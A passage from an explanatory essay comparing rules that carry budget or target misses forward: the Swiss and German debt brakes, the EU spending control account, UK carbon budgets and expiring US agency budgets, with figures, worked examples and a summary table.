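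After the year ends, the government compares the results with the limit. *Debt brake*, a Library of Congress report, explains that the difference goes into a *compensation account*, which the government must balance in later years. If the account's deficit exceeds 6% of the previous year's spending, the law requires the government to eliminate the excess within three years. Extraordinary spending, such as pandemic aid, goes into a separate *amortization account*.

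Since February 2023, Switzerland has treated good and bad results differently. Deficits beyond the limit still count against the compensation account, but surpluses go to the amortization account to pay down pandemic debt. Figures from the Federal Finance Administration show how this worked in 2024:

| Item | Million francs |
| --- | --- |
| Surplus in the ordinary budget | 817 |
| Deficit that the rule would have allowed | 504 |
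| Result compared with the limit | 1,321 better |
| Net extraordinary spending | 897 |
| Improvement in the amortization account | 424 |

The amortization account was still 26.8 billion francs in deficit. At the 2024 pace, clearing the deficit would take about 63 years, or about 20 if extraordinary spending stopped.

Meanwhile, the compensation account had a credit of 20 billion francs, nearly a quarter of a year's federal spending. If the deviations had been pure luck, good and bad years would have tended to cancel out. A credit this large suggests that the forecasts were usually too cautious, which is a reason to correct the forecasts as well as keep the account.

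The government can use the credit to absorb later overruns, but not to plan higher spending. Alliance Sud, a campaign group, criticizes the debt brake because the required debt reduction kept the government from setting money aside for leaner years. A defender can reply that the rule is meant to stop parliament from spending windfalls, and that lower debt leaves more room to borrow in an emergency. But that room helps little if the rule doesn't let the government borrow.

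Germany's constitution, as translated in the Stability Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, treats three kinds of luck differently:

- *The business cycle*: the borrowing limit, normally 0.35% of GDP, rises in downturns and falls in upswings. The government doesn't have to repay what it borrows under this allowance, because good years should offset bad ones.
- *Other deviations*: a *control account* records how far actual borrowing departs from the limit. If the debit exceeds 1.5% of GDP, the government has to reduce it in line with the cycle.
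- *Emergencies*: parliament can vote to exceed the limit after a disaster or another event beyond the government's control, but has to adopt a repayment plan at the same time.

The government therefore has to repay emergency loans taken out after a disaster, even though the disaster is plainly bad luck, but it may leave a moderate overrun on the control account indefinitely. The size of the amounts explains this difference better than their causes, because small deviations can cancel out over time, while emergency loans can be large enough to raise debt for decades.

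The law that implements the control account is stricter than the constitution requires. Once the debit exceeds 1% of GDP, the law lowers the borrowing limit by the excess, but by no more than 0.35% of GDP a year and only when the economy is improving. With a debit of 1.6%, the limit would be lowered by 0.35% of GDP in the first year of improvement and by 0.25% in the second. Correcting only in upswings avoids spending cuts during a recession, when they would do the most harm.

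Germany can also have a credit in one account while owing money under another. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has suggested using credits on the control account to offset emergency loans. A government that had borrowed less than allowed in normal years would then have less to repay after a crisis. In *Sound public finances, stronger investment* (2025), the Bundesbank judges that the debt brake helped keep public finances sound, but still recommends reform.

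### The European Union's control account

The European Union's fiscal rules in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024) also use a control account, but it records spending instead of borrowing. Each country agrees on a path for the growth of its spending over several years. Spending above the path counts as a debit and spending below it as a credit.

The account leaves out interest, the part of unemployment benefits that depends on the business cycle, and one-off measures. It counts tax changes the government makes, but not receipts that rise or fall with the economy. A government therefore doesn't get a debit just because a recession reduces its tax income. In effect, the account tracks a government's effort separately from its results, as diet programmes do.

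The Council of the European Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) gives an example in which spending should grow by 2% a year. The running balance counts credits as negative and includes the slow spending growth of 2024.

| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual growth in spending | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Balance for the year, % of GDP | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
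| Running balance, % of GDP | −0.28 | −0.39 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The country saves early and uses up its credits later, which the rules allow. A debit above 0.3% of GDP in one year, or 0.6% in total, leads to a formal review if the country's debt exceeds 60% and its deficit exceeds 0.5% of GDP. For countries with less debt, the account only provides information.

The annual threshold is much easier to cross by bad luck than the cumulative one. Suppose a government follows its path exactly on average, but each year's result varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2% of GDP. It has about a 7% chance of exceeding the annual threshold in any year, and a 24% chance of doing so at least once in four years. Its chance of exceeding the cumulative threshold at the end of those four years is only about 7%. The Council partly allows for this by having reviewers consider the running balance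 when a country has crossed only the annual threshold.

If a review leads to a formal procedure because of debt, the country normally has to correct its accumulated debits within the original adjustment period. The Council can allow more time if that isn't feasible.

Otherwise, the account returns to zero when the Council approves a new plan. The new path also starts from the latest recorded level of spending, so earlier overspending can become part of the new base, much as a missed inflation target permanently changes the price level. Earlier overspending can still matter, though, because it adds to debt, and a country with more debt may need a stricter path.

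The account has had little effect so far. According to the European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3)* (2026), Spain and Slovenia exceeded the annual threshold in 2025 but not the cumulative one. Both had debt above 60% of GDP, but the Commission did not review either country's debt because it excused their extra defence spending under an escape clause, assuming the Council would approve Spain's request to use it.

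By June 2026, the Council had activated this clause for 17 of the 27 member states. The clause allows extra spending of up to 1.5% of GDP from 2025 to 2028, on the grounds that the need for defence arose from events outside governments' control. Unlike Germany's emergency loans, the extra spending has no repayment plan, although the Commission expects governments to make room for it in their budgets by 2028.

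Good results can also excuse overspending. In the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), Ireland and Cyprus count as compliant because they had budget surpluses, even though their spending grew much faster than recommended. The Commission also proposed ending the deficit procedure against Malta, which had brought its deficit below 3% of GDP ahead of schedule despite overspending by more than 0.6% of GDP in total. The account mostly measures governments' choices, but the consequences still depend partly on results.

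### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. If emissions exceed a period's limit, ministers must propose ways to compensate in later periods. If emissions are below the limit, ministers may add some or all of the unused amount to the next period's limit, after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. They may also borrow up to 1% of the next period's limit.

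One physical argument for carrying unused emissions forward is that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so warming depends mainly on the total emitted. A tonne emitted in 2020 does about as much damage as one emitted in 2015. If Britain had a fixed total to emit, it could emit later what it had saved earlier.

But the limits are maximums, and emitting less is better. A country below its limit has no reason to emit more to make up the difference, just as an agent that needs at least 15 units and already has 17 has no reason to give any back. A surplus can also come from a recession, without any homes being insulated or boilers replaced. If the government uses that surplus to delay this work, later cuts have to be steeper.

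From 2008 to 2012, emissions were 36 million tonnes below the limit, and the government didn't carry the difference forward. From 2013 to 2017, they were 384 million tonnes below. Adding all 384 million to the next limit of 2,544 million would have raised it to 2,928 million, more than the 2,782 million allowed from 2013 to 2017.

The Committee advised against carrying any of the surplus forward, because it came largely from the recession and changes in accounting, not from climate policy. In 2019, the government nevertheless carried forward 88 million tonnes, which it said it would keep in reserve for changes in how emissions are measured. For example, if statisticians find that the country has always emitted more than they thought, the recorded total rises even though actual emissions have not, and the reserve can absorb the difference.

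The same question came up after the 2018 to 2022 period, when emissions were 391 million tonnes below the limit. The Committee again advised against using the surplus, citing the pandemic and the lasting effects of the financial crisis. Carrying the whole surplus forward would have raised the next limit by a fifth.

The Committee's argument depends on separating luck from policy, which is difficult when both affect the same emissions. Never carrying surpluses forward would be simpler, but then a government that cut emissions early would gain no flexibility from doing so. That objection is weak if early cuts also make later limits easier to meet, as replacing a coal plant does.

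### Budgets that expire

Most US government agencies have to commit their annual funds by the end of September or lose them. They are also not allowed to spend more than they have. An agency that faces uncertain costs therefore has reason to hold money back during the year. If no emergency occurs, it has money left over and only a few weeks to use it.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 9% of the annual total, compared with 2% at an even pace.

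An agency may sensibly wait to spend until it knows what it can afford, so a late rush isn't necessarily wasteful. To check for waste, Liebman and Mahoney looked at official quality ratings for large information technology projects. Projects from the last week of the fiscal year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a below-average score, depending on the method of comparison. The ratings cover only one kind of purchase, but they support the suspicion that agencies accept worse projects when they would otherwise lose the money.

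The Department of Justice had special authority to keep unused funds for later technology spending. Its technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year. Its one major technology contract from the last week of the year was rated well above average, although a single contract is little evidence about quality.

Suppose an agency sets aside $10 million for emergencies that don't happen. The best project it can arrange in September would produce 60 cents of value per dollar, while a project next spring would produce a full dollar. If the agency can carry the money forward, it can wait and get $10 million of value instead of the $6 million it would get by spending the money before it expires.

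But legislators may want unused money back, and an agency that can always save it has less reason to admit that its budget is too large. The agency may already hesitate to return money for fear of a smaller budget next year. Limiting how much an agency can carry forward, or for how long, would let it wait for better projects without building up a large fund that nobody reviews.

### How the rules differ

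The table compares the rules by which misses they carry forward, when a correction becomes due and how they deal with luck.

| Rule | What carries forward | Limits and timing | Treatment of luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation target | Nothing | None needed | Forgives all past misses |
| Price-level target | Both high and low inflation | Bank chooses the pace | Corrects all misses |
| Fed, 2020 to 2025 | Persistently low inflation only | "For some time" | Corrects one side |
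| Swiss debt brake | Deficits; surpluses repay emergency debt | Three years for the excess over 6% of spending | Allows for the cycle; separate account for emergencies |
| German debt brake | Both, but only debits require action | Above 1% of GDP, in upswings | Allows for the cycle; repayment plan for emergencies |
| EU control account | Both, until the next plan | 0.3% of GDP a year or 0.6% in total | Leaves out most luck with revenue; escape clauses |
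| UK carbon budgets | Excess always; surplus if ministers agree | Borrowing up to 1% of the next limit | Ministers judge each surplus |
| Expiring US budgets | Nothing | End of September | Agency loses what it doesn't use |

Few of these rules are symmetric, and the asymmetry usually protects against the error its designers feared most. The Fed worried about low inflation, while the Swiss and German rules guard against too much debt. An asymmetric rule works as long as the feared error remains the main danger. The Fed's rule lasted five years because high inflation became the greater danger, whereas a government's temptation to overspend is more permanent.

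The thresholds in the debt rules serve the same purpose as the employer's policy of ignoring small deviations in the pace of hiring. They save governments from changing taxes or spending over an error that the next year may cancel. But a threshold lets a government run up a debit just below it and stay there. This can happen with the German account because it has no fixed closing date. The EU limits the problem by closing the account with each plan, but this forgives whatever remains.

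Rules that excuse bad luck also depend on who decides what counts as luck. A formula that adjusts for the business cycle is hard to manipulate in any one year, but it can be wrong. Parliaments and ministers can consider more facts, but they benefit from calling an overrun an emergency or a surplus an achievement. In Britain, an independent committee gives public advice before ministers decide. This makes a convenient decision easier to spot, but in 2019 the advice didn't stop the government from carrying part of the surplus forward.
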